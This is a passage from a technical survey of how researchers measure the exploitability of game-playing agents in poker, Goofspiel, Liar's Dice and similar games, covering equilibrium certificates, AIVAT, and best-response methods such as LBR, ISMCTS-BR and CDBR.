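Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, showed how to compute an upper bound on exploitability that does not depend on such constants. Their method explores part of the game. For the rest, it needs only a lower and an upper limit on the payoffs. A certificate consists of the explored part and a pair of strategies whose exploitability can be bounded using these limits.

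Suppose an agent always opens with move A, and its opponent has three replies. Two end the game, with payoffs to the agent of 0.1 and 0.2. The third leads to an unexplored part of the game where the rules guarantee the agent at least 0. The agent therefore gets at least 0 against any opponent. Its only other opening is B, to which the opponent has a reply that ends the game with a payoff to the agent of 0.05. The opponent can limit the agent to at most 0.1 after A and 0.05 after B, so the game value is at most 0.1. The agent's exploitability is therefore at most 0.1 − 0 = 0.1, whatever the unexplored parts contain.

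To find a certificate in a two-player zero-sum game, Zhang and Sandholm solve two versions of the explored part. One version assigns every unexplored branch the upper limit of the first player's payoff there, and the other assigns the lower limit. The true game value lies between the two results, and their difference bounds the sum of both players' exploitabilities. If the difference is too large, the algorithm explores the branches that the players would enter if each assumed the limit more favorable to them, then solves both versions again. Checking a finished certificate takes time proportional to the certificate's size, not the game's.

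They tried this on Goofspiel, a card game in which the players bid for prizes. When each player has six bidding cards, the game tree has about two million nodes, and the algorithm found an exact equilibrium after exploring 13% of them. When the second player could see the first player's bids, it needed to explore only about 1%. They also solved a version of Leduc hold'em that is infinite because it allows unlimited raises.

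However, some games have no small certificates. Zhang and Sandholm proved this with repeated matching pennies in which only one player learns what the other chose. As rounds are added, a certificate with a small error has to grow almost in proportion to the size of the game. Even in games with no hidden information, and under favourable assumptions, a certificate's size is roughly the square root of the game's size, which would be 10⁸⁰ for a game with 10¹⁶⁰ decision points.

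In no-limit hold'em, if the certificate leaves out one of the opponent's possible opening bets, the only obvious limit on what the opponent can win by making it is the agent's whole stack. An optimistic opponent would always make that bet, so the upper bound would be 200 big blinds. The certificate would need to include every such bet or a much tighter limit on its value.

### Exact scores in small games

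The usual substitute is to run the same search method in a game small enough to compute an exact best response. This requires writing down the agent's complete strategy, which can be difficult when a search depends on earlier searches in the same game, as it can in Student of Games. Schmid and colleagues therefore ran the search at every public state in order, 50 times with different random seeds, and measured the exploitability of each resulting strategy. In Leduc hold'em and on a small Scotland Yard map, exploitability fell with more training and with more search per move.

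Brown and colleagues measured ReBeL's exploitability in small versions of Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice. With one six-sided die per player, it was at most 0.024, compared with 0.002 for ordinary CFR run on the whole game for the same number of iterations. They also tested ReBeL in a simplified no-limit hold'em where both players check or call until the turn. On one fixed set of four public cards, it was about as exploitable as a strategy produced by 125 iterations of ordinary CFR.

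A bad score in a small game is strong evidence against a method. For example, *Student of Games* reports Leduc results for a widely used search that guesses the hidden cards and has no guarantee of approaching an equilibrium. The search's exploitability was at least 465 mbb/g at every setting tested.

In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), language models wrote search programs and improved them by testing them in matches, without trying to reduce exploitability. The best combination of components had an exploitability of 0.91 chips per hand in Leduc. Adding a component that inferred the opponent's hidden cards from their actions raised this to 1.21, which is worse than folding every hand and losing the one-chip ante. Exploitability also rose in Liar's Dice, from 0.47 to 0.57. The suggested explanation is that a worst-case opponent can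 choose actions that mislead the program about the opponent's cards.

A good score in a small game is harder to generalize to a larger one, because the small game may not need the approximations that cause trouble in the large one. LAMIR, the agent introduced in Kubíček and Lisý's *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025), learns to group information sets and then searches the simplified game. In Goofspiel with five cards, no public state contains more than 30 information sets, so LAMIR can keep them all separate. With enough groups, it was less exploitable than the agent trained alongside it without search. In the largest versions they tried, more than 10¹⁸ states can be consistent with what both players know, and LAMIR has to group information sets heavily.

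For these games, Kubíček and Lisý could report only win rates against agents that do not search. The table compares two ways of grouping.

| Cards in Goofspiel | Grouping by legal moves | Grouping by the learned strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54.5% | 61.6% |
| 13 | 60.7% | 58.3% |
| 15 | 80.5% | 61.8% |

Grouping by the learned strategy did better with 10 cards but much worse with 15. A designer who tested only the smaller game could therefore choose the wrong setting, although these results are win rates and don't measure exploitability.

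Poker agents have the same problem with bets. Student of Games considers one bet size per hand in no-limit hold'em, chosen at random between half the pot and the full pot, and ReBeL considers at most nine actions. The bot that translated bets had few weaknesses in its restricted game and very large ones outside it. Searching from the actual bet should reduce losses of that kind. Because bet sizes in Leduc are fixed, exact scores there cannot show how large that reduction is or how much the restrictions weaken the agents.

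### AIVAT and the measurement of small margins

When researchers have to estimate winnings by playing hands, luck can hide even a large difference between players. The AIVAT method removes much of this luck from the results. Schmid, one of its developers, notes that it works for any game, not just poker.

AIVAT needs an estimate of how much each hand is worth in each situation, which DeepStack's value function can supply. After each card is dealt, AIVAT compares the estimated value with the average over all the cards that could have been dealt. Suppose DeepStack's position is worth 2 big blinds on average before the river, and the river card raises it to 5. AIVAT subtracts the difference of 3 from DeepStack's result as luck. It makes the same kind of correction when an agent chooses an action at random with known probabilities.

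These corrections average to zero because AIVAT uses the true probabilities of the cards and actions. The result is therefore unbiased even if the value estimates are poor, though poor estimates remove less noise. AIVAT cannot correct for a human's choices because the probabilities of those choices are unknown.

DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won 492 ± 220 mbb/g. With AIVAT's variance correction, the estimate was 486 ± 40. At these noise levels, a margin of ±50 would require about 870,000 hands without AIVAT and 29,000 with it. AIVAT also narrowed the margins for individual players. The top-ranked professional, Martin Sturc, won 515 ± 575 mbb/g from DeepStack in actual chips over 3,000 hands, but his AIVAT estimate was a loss of 70 ± 119.

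Student of Games beat a 2019 version of Slumbot by only 7 ± 3 mbb/g over 3.1 million hands, measured with AIVAT. Without AIVAT, at the noise level of DeepStack's matches, the margin of error would have been about ±26 mbb/g, too wide to show which agent was ahead.

AIVAT can also reduce the noise in a lower bound on exploitability, and it can remove more noise there because the strategies of both the tested agent and the responder are known. *OpenHoldem* recommends it for scoring a responder trained by reinforcement learning. AIVAT makes a small win easier to detect, but LBR loses to DeepStack, so a useful bound would require a stronger responder.

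## Slumbot and responders built by learning and search

LBR's results depend on settings that researchers choose by hand, and its assumption that both players check and call to the end makes sense only in poker. Two later responders drop that assumption. ISMCTS-BR learns the values of positions by playing against the tested agent, and continual depth-limited best response uses their values under optimal play. Researchers tried both on Slumbot, Eric Jackson's no-limit bot, which had lost about 4,000 mbb/g to LBR. Both won far less, but they played a different version of Slumbot, against which LBR also won much less.

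### How ISMCTS-BR chooses an action

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers and colleagues, 2022) introduced information set Monte Carlo tree search best response (ISMCTS-BR), a general method for finding approximate best responses. Monte Carlo tree search plays out many possible continuations of a game and concentrates on the moves that have done best so far. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, combines this search with a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the value of positions. ISMCTS-BR extends this approach to games with hidden information and uses it against a single opponent with a fixed strategy.

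Whenever the responder has to act, it runs a series of simulations. In each one:

- It deals the tested agent a hidden hand at random, using the probabilities in the agent's exact range.
- It plays the hand forward. The agent's simulated actions come from its real strategy, and the responder picks its own actions with a rule that balances good results against the need to try other options.
- When it reaches a situation that is not yet in the search tree, it adds the situation and asks the network how much the responder can expect to win from there. If the hand ends first, it uses the actual payoff.
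- It adds the result to the running average of every action it took along the way.

The rule for picking the responder's actions gives each one a score. In AlphaZero's version of the rule,

score = average result + c × prior × √N / (1 + n)

The prior is the probability that the network assigns to the action, N is the number of simulations that have reached this decision, n is the number of those simulations that took the action, and c sets the weight on exploration.

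Suppose c is 1 and 100 simulations have reached a decision. Checking was chosen in 90 of them, with an average result of 0.30 and a prior of 0.6, so its score is 0.30 + 0.6 × 10/91 ≈ 0.37. Betting was chosen in the other 10, with an average of 0.20 and a prior of 0.4, so its score is 0.20 + 0.4 × 10/11 ≈ 0.56. The next simulation therefore bets, even though betting has the lower average. If betting keeps returning 0.20, its bonus shrinks and the search goes back to checking.

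Using the exact range can change the responder's decision. In the earlier example of how LBR tracks a range, a bet raised the probability that the agent held a strong hand from 30% to 63%. If the agent has bet 4 big blinds into a pot of 2, and the responder's hand beats only the weak hands, then calling is worth

0.37 × 6 − 0.63 × 4 = −0.30

if nobody bets again, so the responder should fold. A search that ignored the bet would deal the agent a strong hand in only 30% of simulations. It would value the call at 0.70 × 6 − 0.30 × 4 = 3.00 and lose money by calling. The standard form of information set search does not draw hidden hands from the exact range. Timbers and colleagues note that it can exploit basic agents but does not converge to a best response, however long it runs.

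The responder has access to the agent's hidden hand within a simulation but must not act on it. ISMCTS-BR therefore keeps one set of averages for each of the responder's information sets, combining results from every hand the agent might hold.

The network learns from hands that the responder plays against the agent. For each decision, the program records π, the share of simulations that took each action, and z, the responder's final winnings. The network outputs its own action probabilities p and a value v, and training adjusts its weights θ to reduce

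(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The constant c here is not the one in the search rule. The squared difference penalises errors in the predicted values, the sum pushes the network's outputs towards the moves favoured by the search, and the last term keeps the weights small. As the network improves, the searches also improve and produce better training examples.

### Access and computing

ISMCTS-BR needs much more information about the agent than an ordinary opponent would have. To track the agent's range, it needs the agent's action probabilities for every hidden hand at each point in the play, and it consults the agent's strategy again in every simulation. It must also store a probability for each hidden state, which is easy in hold'em, where the agent can hold 1,225 different hands, but impossible in some other games.

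The responder can use an approximation of the agent's strategy in its simulations. If the agent is too slow, researchers can train a second network to imitate it. If the agent returns only a move, they can estimate its move probabilities by querying it many times. In Go, Timbers and colleagues used AlphaZero's network without its search as the simulated opponent. Such substitutes weaken the lower bound, but it remains valid.

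The method takes a lot of computing. Each experiment used about 128 of Google's TPUv4 machine-learning chips to play games and 4 TPUv2 chips to train the network. Training ran for 100,000 steps, an eighth as many as AlphaZero's. Each step used 2,048 examples, for a total of about 205 million. Testing each new agent requires a new training run, whereas LBR needs no training.

### Calibration against exact scores

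Timbers and colleagues first tested ISMCTS-BR in small games where they could compute exact best responses. They ran it against a random agent and against an approximate equilibrium from only ten iterations of CFR+, which is still clearly exploitable. The table gives ISMCTS-BR's result as a percentage of exact NashConv. In Scotland Yard, detectives chase a fugitive who is usually hidden. Timbers and colleagues made the four small maps for these tests.

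| Game | Random agent | CFR+ after 10 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc hold'em | 98% | – |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards | 97% | 99.9% |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards | 95% | 95.7% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards | 97% | 99.5% |
| Scotland Yard, Glasses | 99% | 94.9% |
| Scotland Yard, War Museum | 96% | 99.9% |
| Scotland Yard, Queen Mary's Garden | 98% | 99.6% |
| Scotland Yard, Kennington Double | 99% | 97.6% |

These are good results, but the agents are weak. The responder also came close to the exact value against CFR+ strategies trained for more iterations, though a small error is a large percentage of a low exploitability. A responder that falls 0.02 short of a best response finds 98% of an exploitability of 1.00 but none of an exploitability of 0.02.

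In limit hold'em, Timbers and colleagues compared ISMCTS-BR with LBR and exact scores. The figures are NashConv in mbb/g, which is twice the exploitability.

| Tested agent | ISMCTS-BR | LBR | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always calls | 2,270 | 2,310 | 2,330 |
| Plays at random | 7,960 | 5,690 | 8,800 |

LBR does very well against the agent that always calls, because LBR's assumption about future play is exactly right for that agent. Against the random agent, ISMCTS-BR won 40% more than LBR, probably because a random agent facing repeated bets will eventually fold, while LBR looks only one action ahead and counts only the first chance of a fold.

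The exact score for the random agent is doubtful. Slides from the 2011 talk by Johanson and colleagues give a uniformly random player an exploitability of 3,466 mbb/g, or 6,932 in NashConv, so no responder could win 7,960 from that player. Either the two random agents differed, perhaps in how often they folded, or one of the figures is wrong. The claim that ISMCTS-BR found 90% of the random agent's exploitability depends on the exact score, but the comparison with LBR does not.

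ISMCTS-BR did worst against agents that always raise. In limit hold'em, a best response to such an agent wins 3,698 mbb/g. ISMCTS-BR found 89% of that and missed about 400 mbb/g, roughly the entire exploitability of PULPO, the program with the highest total winnings in the 2010 competition. The error may differ against other agents, but one that large would have hidden the weaknesses of almost all the 2010 limit bots.

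Timbers and colleagues also ran tests in a version of no-limit hold'em with only four actions: fold, call, a pot-sized bet and all-in. They reported winnings per hand rather than NashConv. A responder can win at most about 50 big blinds per hand from an agent that never folds and ignores its cards. ISMCTS-BR won 49.7 from an agent that always calls, and LBR won 49.0.

The difference was much larger for an agent that calls half the time and raises half the time. LBR's best result had been 24.4 big blinds per hand, and Lisý and Bowling had suggested that this agent was less exploitable than one that always calls, because its raises force the responder to fold or to commit chips with little information. ISMCTS-BR won 47.9 big blinds per hand. The agent's raise sizes may have differed between the two tests, since only Timbers and colleagues restricted the bet sizes. Even so, LBR's result was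 probably low more because of LBR's own limitations than because the agent is hard to exploit.

A learning responder also gives some idea of how hard a weakness is to find, which exploitability does not measure. In Leduc hold'em, an agent that always folds has an exploitability of 1.00, and a CFR+ strategy from seven iterations has one of 1.01. ISMCTS-BR eventually exploited both but took longer to learn to beat the CFR+ strategy.

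### ISMCTS-BR against Slumbot

Timbers and colleagues also ran ISMCTS-BR against Slumbot, but not exactly the version that Lisý and Bowling had tested. Jackson gave them data files for Slumbot 2016, and they ran these with newer code and the settings he thought would match the original most closely.

ISMCTS-BR won 1,259 mbb/g from this reconstruction, using the same four actions as before. That is about 500 mbb/g more than the bot would lose by folding every hand. Timbers and colleagues give no margin of error.

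LBR had won at most 763 mbb/g against the original bot when it chose its actions in every round, and up to 4,020 mbb/g when it had to check and call in the first two rounds. ISMCTS-BR won more than the unrestricted versions of LBR but less than a third as much as the best restricted version.

If the two bots had been the same, ISMCTS-BR would have done poorly. LBR won 4,020 by checking and calling until the turn, and ISMCTS-BR could have done the same because it had the same four actions. A best response limited to those actions would therefore have won at least 4,020, and ISMCTS-BR would have won less than a third of that.

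Timbers and colleagues attribute LBR's advantage to hand-tuning. Lisý and Bowling built the waiting into LBR's rules, while ISMCTS-BR had to learn any such plan, which is probably difficult. Waiting helps only if the responder has already learned to exploit the agent on the turn and river, and early in training it has not. Until then, it can make small, quick profits by betting before the flop and taking the pot when the agent folds.

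LBR also has better information about each position, because it computes its chance of winning a showdown exactly. ISMCTS-BR learns from individual hands, where luck can decide who wins a pot of 400 big blinds. Timbers and colleagues did not test how much either difficulty affected the result.

These explanations assume that the reconstruction is as exploitable as the original. A later experiment showed that it probably isn't, at least not in the same way.

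### Continual depth-limited best response

Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021) proposed a responder called continual depth-limited best response (CDBR) in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*. It looks further ahead than LBR but does not have to be trained for each new opponent. Like DeepStack, CDBR solves the next part of the game and relies on a value function for what comes after, but it looks for the most profitable strategy against the tested agent rather than one that is safe against any opponent.

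CDBR works as follows:

- It takes the part of the game from the current point down to a depth limit, such as three actions ahead.
- Within this part, it fixes the agent's actions at the probabilities in the agent's real strategy.
- Beyond the depth limit, it assumes that both players play optimally and gets the resulting values from the value function.
- It finds the responder's most profitable strategy under these assumptions and uses it to act.
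- When play goes beyond the part it has solved, it solves the next part in the same way, keeping the strategy it has already used in the earlier parts.

CDBR runs CFR for the responder while the agent's strategy stays fixed. It cannot choose the best action for each of the responder's hands separately, because the values beyond the depth limit depend on the responder's whole range. If the responder bet only its strong hands, an optimal opponent would fold to later bets, and the strong hands would win less. CDBR needs less computation than DeepStack's kind of search, because it does not have to protect itself against opponents who might have played differently earlier in the hand.

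CDBR uses the same value function for every opponent, so it can respond immediately to a strategy it has never faced. ISMCTS-BR has to learn a new network for each agent. Milec and colleagues wanted an immediate response because they were mainly interested in programs that model their opponent during play and exploit it.

### What CDBR guarantees and what it can miss

CDBR tends to underestimate its own winnings because it assumes that the agent plays optimally beyond the depth limit, which the agent does not do. CDBR is therefore guaranteed to win at least the game value in expectation, while LBR is not. In the first part of the game, the responder could follow an equilibrium strategy, which would secure at least the game value, so the strategy it chooses must have an estimated value at least that high. In the next part, CDBR replaces the assumed optimal opponent with the real agent, which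 can only raise the responder's expected winnings. The same holds at every later step.

With approximate calculations, the guarantee becomes

winnings ≥ game value − (K × ε_R + M × ε_V)

K is the number of parts solved, ε_R is the error in solving each one, ε_V is the largest error of the value function, and M is the total number of information sets at the depth limits. As with DeepStack's theorem, M is so large in hold'em that the formula guarantees little in practice. But with an exact value function, CDBR never loses on average over both seats.

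Milec and colleagues compared CDBR with LBR in Leduc hold'em against strategies from short CFR runs. CDBR did about as well as LBR when it looked only one action ahead, and better as its depth increased. LBR stopped winning against the strategy from 34 CFR iterations and lost more as the number of iterations rose, while CDBR's winnings never fell below zero.

But a guarantee of at least the game value is weak, and CDBR can miss most of an agent's exploitability. Milec and colleagues illustrate this with a small game in which the responder and the agent each choose heads or tails:

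- If both choose heads, the responder wins 1.
- If they choose differently, the responder wins nothing.
- If both choose tails, the agent decides whether to pay the responder 1 or 10.

A sensible agent would always pay 1. Suppose the tested agent chooses heads two-thirds of the time and always pays 10 when both choose tails. A best response always chooses tails and wins ⅓ × 10 = 3.33 on average. If CDBR's lookahead stops just before the agent's last decision, it assumes a payment of 1. It then values tails at 0.33 and heads at 0.67, so it always chooses heads and wins 0.67. An equilibrium player would choose each side half the time and win 2.00 without trying to exploit the agent.

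A deeper search would solve the problem in this game, but it does not always help. Milec and colleagues found that CDBR sometimes won less when they increased the depth, because it exploited an early mistake and so never reached a part of the game where the agent would have made a larger one. LBR has a similar problem when its early bets end the hand before the agent can make a bigger mistake.

Milec and colleagues also compared how CDBR and ISMCTS-BR perform against agents that play at random. The table gives the percentage of a best response's gain that each responder achieved. The last column gives this percentage for the equilibrium strategy that wins the most from the agent.

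| Game | ISMCTS-BR | CDBR, 1 action | CDBR, 3 actions | CDBR, 5 actions | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc hold'em | 98% | 74.4% | 96% | 97.1% | 32.6% |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards | 97% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% | 77.1% |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards | 95% | 93.5% | 100% | 100% | 50.4% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards | 97% | 90.7% | 100% | 100% | 45.9% |

CDBR had an advantage here because Milec and colleagues gave it exact values computed by linear programming, while ISMCTS-BR had to learn its values from experience. In a large game, CDBR would also have to rely on approximate values.

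### The same Slumbot strategy against three responders

Milec and colleagues then ran CDBR against Slumbot in full-size no-limit hold'em, again with only folding, calling, pot-sized bets and all-in bets. Jackson supplied the strategy and confirmed that it was the one he had given to Timbers and colleagues, which differed from the one Lisý and Bowling had tested. Milec and colleagues therefore ran LBR again on the newer strategy.

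The table lists the results for both versions in mbb/g, with 95% confidence intervals where the papers report them.

| Slumbot version | Responder | Bets it could make | Rounds in which it chose | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2016 | LBR | None (fold or call only) | All four | 522 ± 50 |
| Original 2016 | LBR | 56 sizes | All four | 763 ± 84 |
| Original 2016 | LBR | 56 sizes | Last two | 3,763 ± 104 |
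| Original 2016 | LBR | Pot-sized and all-in | Last two | 4,020 ± 115 |
| Reconstruction | ISMCTS-BR | Pot-sized and all-in | All four | 1,259 |
| Reconstruction | LBR | Pot-sized and all-in | All four | 1,388 ± 150 |
| Reconstruction | CDBR | Pot-sized and all-in | All four | 1,774 ± 137 |

LBR won 1,388 mbb/g against the reconstruction. ISMCTS-BR won 1,259 mbb/g, which is within LBR's margin of error, so the two did about equally well against the same agent. Milec and colleagues also tried making LBR check and call in the first two rounds, a setting that had won 4,020 mbb/g against the original, but found that this no longer helped.

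Nobody has explained why the two versions of Slumbot differ so much. They cannot be the same strategy with a little noise, since the setting that won about 4,000 mbb/g from the original gave no advantage against the reconstruction. Each bound therefore applies to only one version. The original's exploitability is at least about 4,000 mbb/g, and the reconstruction's is at least about 1,800. The reconstruction may be much less exploitable, or it may have weaknesses that none of the three responders found.

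CDBR won about 390 mbb/g more than LBR, a statistically significant difference, and 515 mbb/g more than ISMCTS-BR. The second comparison is less certain because the ISMCTS-BR result comes without a margin of error, but Milec and colleagues calculate that the difference would be significant if Timbers and colleagues had played more than 50,000 hands. All three responders had the same four actions, so a best response limited to those actions would win at least as much as CDBR. ISMCTS-BR therefore won substantially less than that best response would, even though it had trained specifically against this bot and CDBR had not.

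None of the three figures measures how exploitable the reconstruction is to other bet sizes. LBR won slightly less from the original with 56 bet sizes than with two, which suggests that extra sizes might not raise the figures much. But LBR cannot plan several bets ahead, and neither CDBR nor ISMCTS-BR had the extra sizes available.

CDBR is good for measuring exploitability but risky for actual play, because a strategy that fits one opponent closely can lose heavily to another. Milec and colleagues developed a safer variant. It solves a modified game in which the opponent follows the expected strategy with probability p and otherwise plays as well as possible. When p is 0.5, the responder's own exploitability cannot exceed its gain from the expected opponent, leaving aside calculation errors. In Leduc hold'em, its exploitability rarely reached a tenth of that gain.

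### OpenHoldem's trained responder

*OpenHoldem* describes a simpler way to train a responder for no-limit hold'em. The researcher treats the tested agent as part of the environment and trains the responder with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The paper's example is DQN, which learns from experience to predict the eventual reward of each action. After training, the two play a long match, and the responder's average winnings give the lower bound.

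This responder needs only the chance to play against the agent, while LBR, CDBR and ISMCTS-BR need the agent's strategy. It could therefore test a bot whose owner will not share the strategy. But it has to learn what the agent's bets mean from noisy results, whereas the other three can calculate the agent's range exactly.

The paper proposes this method as part of its standard set of tests but reports no results for it. Results would have been useful, because LBR found no weakness in OpenHoldem's two strongest agents. LBR lost 336 mbb/g over 40,000 hands to an agent trained by reinforcement learning, and it lost to an agent modelled on DeepStack in all four settings, by 27 to 708 mbb/g.

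OpenHoldem does report matches between its own agents and the Slumbot on Jackson's public website. Each agent played 100,000 hands, and the researchers used AIVAT to reduce the noise:

- Agent trained by reinforcement learning: won 111 mbb/g
- Agent modelled on DeepStack: won 103 mbb/g
- Agent that follows rules written by a skilled player: won 57 mbb/g
- Agent that looks up a CFR strategy for an abstract game: lost 20 mbb/g

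These agents are legal opponents, so their winnings are also lower bounds on the exploitability of the website's Slumbot. The highest of these bounds is 111 mbb/g, less than a tenth of what any of the three responders won from the reconstruction. The figures are not directly comparable because the website may run yet another version of the bot. Also, none of these four agents was trying to exploit Slumbot in particular.

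In their usual form, LBR, CDBR and ISMCTS-BR need the bot's action probabilities, so they cannot run against the website, which shows only the bot's actions. A responder that learns from play alone could be used there, but it would probably need far more than 100,000 hands. ISMCTS-BR trained on about 205 million examples with full access to the strategy and still won less than CDBR.

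## Deep reinforcement-learning agents in mid-sized and larger games

Unlike DeepStack and its successors, which compute a new strategy whenever they have to act, many agents trained by reinforcement learning do no search. Training teaches a neural network to turn what the player has seen so far into a probability for each legal move, and during play the agent draws its moves from those probabilities. If a game has only a few million information sets, a program can query the network at every one and compute an exact best response. In larger games, researchers train a second network to beat the first.

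### Five games with exact scores

For years, most exact exploitability scores for deep reinforcement-learning agents came from very small games such as Leduc hold'em. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, consider such games a poor test. An agent can do well in Leduc by learning precise probabilities for a few recurring situations, while in a large game it must play sensibly in situations it has never seen. They therefore wrote code that quickly computes exploitability in five games with 6,000 to 29,000 times as many information sets as Leduc.

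In Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice. The players take turns making ever higher claims about how many of the four dice show a certain face, until one of them challenges the last claim. The other four games are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex on a three-by-three board, in which neither player can see the other's pieces. (In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board.) A player who tries to move to an occupied cell must choose another or, in the "abrupt" versions, loses the turn.

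| Game | States | Information sets | Game value for the first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 0.24 billion | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

All claims in Liar's Dice are public, so the program can go through the public states once, much as Johanson and colleagues did for limit hold'em. The board games have hardly any public information to organise the calculation around. For these games, the program stores only the players' strategies, computes payoffs as needed, and divides the work among processor threads by the first two moves, which have 81 possible combinations. Computing one score takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds on ordinary hardware.

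In Dark Hex, a perfect first player always wins. The second player's game value is therefore −1, the worst possible result, so no strategy for that seat can be exploitable. An agent's exploitability comes entirely from its play in the first seat.

### Seven training methods compared

Learning by self-play can fail badly in games with hidden information. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that plays too much rock teaches its opponent to play paper, which teaches the agent to play scissors, and the two can go round in circles without ever approaching the equilibrium. Researchers therefore developed training methods based on algorithms that provably approach one. Rudolph and colleagues tested four methods with a game-theoretic design:

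- NFSP trains each player to respond to the average of its opponent's past strategies.
- PSRO keeps a growing collection of strategies, finds an equilibrium among them, and trains a new best response to it.
- ESCHER is a version of CFR that uses neural networks.
- R-NaD, developed for the board game Stratego, penalises the agent for moving away from a reference strategy and updates that reference from time to time.

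They compared these with three general-purpose policy-gradient methods, PPO, PPG and MMD. A policy-gradient method makes a move more likely if it turned out better than expected. All three also limit how much the strategy can change at once and reward the agent for keeping some randomness. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a standard method for single-agent problems, and researchers had mostly used it in these games as a weak baseline.

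For each method and game, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 combinations of training settings, three times each, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then trained ten new agents with each of the five best combinations, which added 1,750 runs. This second round removed the bias from picking the best of many noisy results. Each of the 7,000 runs lasted 10 million steps.

The three general-purpose methods produced the least exploitable agents overall and were roughly level. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER did poorly in every game. PSRO did poorly in most, though some of its runs in Dark Hex reached an exact equilibrium. That may be because the first player in Dark Hex has a deterministic strategy that always wins. If a randomised strategy always wins, so does every deterministic strategy it mixes. Matches between the agents gave a similar ranking to exploitability,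 unlike in the 2010 poker competition.

The exact scores show that PPO can produce agents with fairly low exploitability if the designer tunes it properly. Part of that tuning was to reward randomness more than is usual in single-agent problems. The results don't show that the game-theoretic methods are inferior in general, because four of the five games are closely related, PSRO alone has dozens of variants, and preliminary experiments suggested that all seven methods would keep improving beyond 10 million steps.

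### Early responders: simulated robots

Larger games may also have too many possible hidden states for a responder to track all of them, the way LBR and ISMCTS-BR do in hold'em. The responder can instead learn from the results of play alone, as *OpenHoldem* proposes for poker.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained responders against agents controlling simulated robots that wrestle, take penalty kicks or try to run past each other. The agents had trained by self-play for at least 680 million timesteps. The responders trained with PPO for 20 million, less than 3% as long. They could play any number of games against the agent but had no access to the inside of its network, and they received a reward only at the end of each game.

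In one game, a runner has to reach a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. The blocker that had trained alongside the runner won 47% of games. A responder trained against that runner won 86%, although it only lay on the ground in a contorted position.

The responder won because its posture, as an input to the runner's network, evidently made the runner choose bad movements, not because it obstructed the runner. Gleave and colleagues tested this by feeding the runner a fixed, typical starting position in place of its opponent's real one. The runner then won 99% of games against the responder, although it got worse against the ordinary blocker, which won 78%. An unfamiliar sight alone was not enough to beat the normal runner, since an opponent that did nothing won less than 1% of games against it.

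The 86% win rate gives a lower bound on the exploitability of the runner and the ordinary blocker as a pair. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the blocker could raise its average from −0.06 to 0.72 by switching to the responder's strategy. The runner's gain from switching cannot be negative, so the pair's NashConv is at least about 0.78 and its exploitability at least about 0.39. The win rate does not bound the runner's exploitability alone, because the two roles are unequal and nobody knows the game value.

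The results were less clear in a sumo match between humanoid robots, where a player that falls over loses. The responders learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. Kneeling won 88% of games against one tested agent, which kept falling over as it tried to tackle its opponent, but only 62% and 45% against two others. Ordinary opponents did better against those two, so a researcher who relied only on the trained responders would have underestimated how often they could be beaten.

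Gleave and colleagues could make an agent resist a particular responder by training it further against that responder, but when they repeated the attack, they found a new responder that beat the retrained agent. Researchers later used the same general approach against Go programs.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar test to agents from several training methods, using PPO responders trained until they stopped improving. The responders won more than half their games against every agent, and 99% against one that had first trained in a single-player setting. The paper concludes that none of the methods came close to an equilibrium. The 99% win rate supports that conclusion for that agent, but a win rate only slightly above half would show that an agent is exploitable without showing that it is far from equilibrium.

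### Solly

Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used trained responders to track the progress of their agent, Solly, which plays a reduced form of the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Each player gets three private digits from 1 to 3. Players take turns bidding on how many times a digit appears across all hands, and each bid must be higher than the last. When everyone else has challenged a bid, the bidder may stand by it or make one higher bid. If the final bid is correct, the bidder collects one unit from every other player, and otherwise pays each of them one unit.

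Solly learned by self-play using R-NaD. Dewey and colleagues froze copies of it at various points in training and trained DQN responders against each copy. They trained a separate responder for each position at the table, for one million steps. In the three-player game, the responder faced two copies of the same frozen Solly.

The responders won about 1.0 units per round against a copy with only 10,000 steps of training. They won about 0.25 against later copies, with no material difference between the three positions. A player who won every round with a successful bid would average 2. Solly had finished ahead of two elite human players by 0.17 units per round over 100 rounds, with a standard error of 0.15, so that match did not show that a responder could win about 0.25 per round against it.

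The fall from 1.0 to 0.25 shows that Solly became harder for these responders to exploit. Its true exploitability may have fallen less, since a better agent can also be harder to learn against and the responders' training time did not increase. Dewey and colleagues tried a responder with hidden layers four times as large, but it did not score higher, so network size probably wasn't the limit. They did not test whether longer training or another learning method would have exploited Solly more.

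A different kind of responder, such as ISMCTS-BR, would have been feasible here. The designers had Solly's full strategy, and two opponents can hold only 27 × 27 = 729 combinations of ordered hands, few enough for such a responder to track. Most of the game's roughly 10¹⁷ states come from the many possible bidding sequences.

Solly also plays a two-player version, where a responder's expected winnings can give a lower bound on Solly's exploitability. Over 1,000 hands, a responder won 0.12 units per hand, with a standard error of 0.03. If it played both positions equally often, Solly's exploitability is at least about 0.06 with 97.5% confidence. Elite humans won 0.04 units per hand over 100 hands, with a standard error of 0.10, which is consistent with no advantage. Even an edge as large as the responder's 0.12 would take about 270 hands to distinguish from luck. Two language models each lost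 to Solly over 1,000 hands, so their results give no useful bound.

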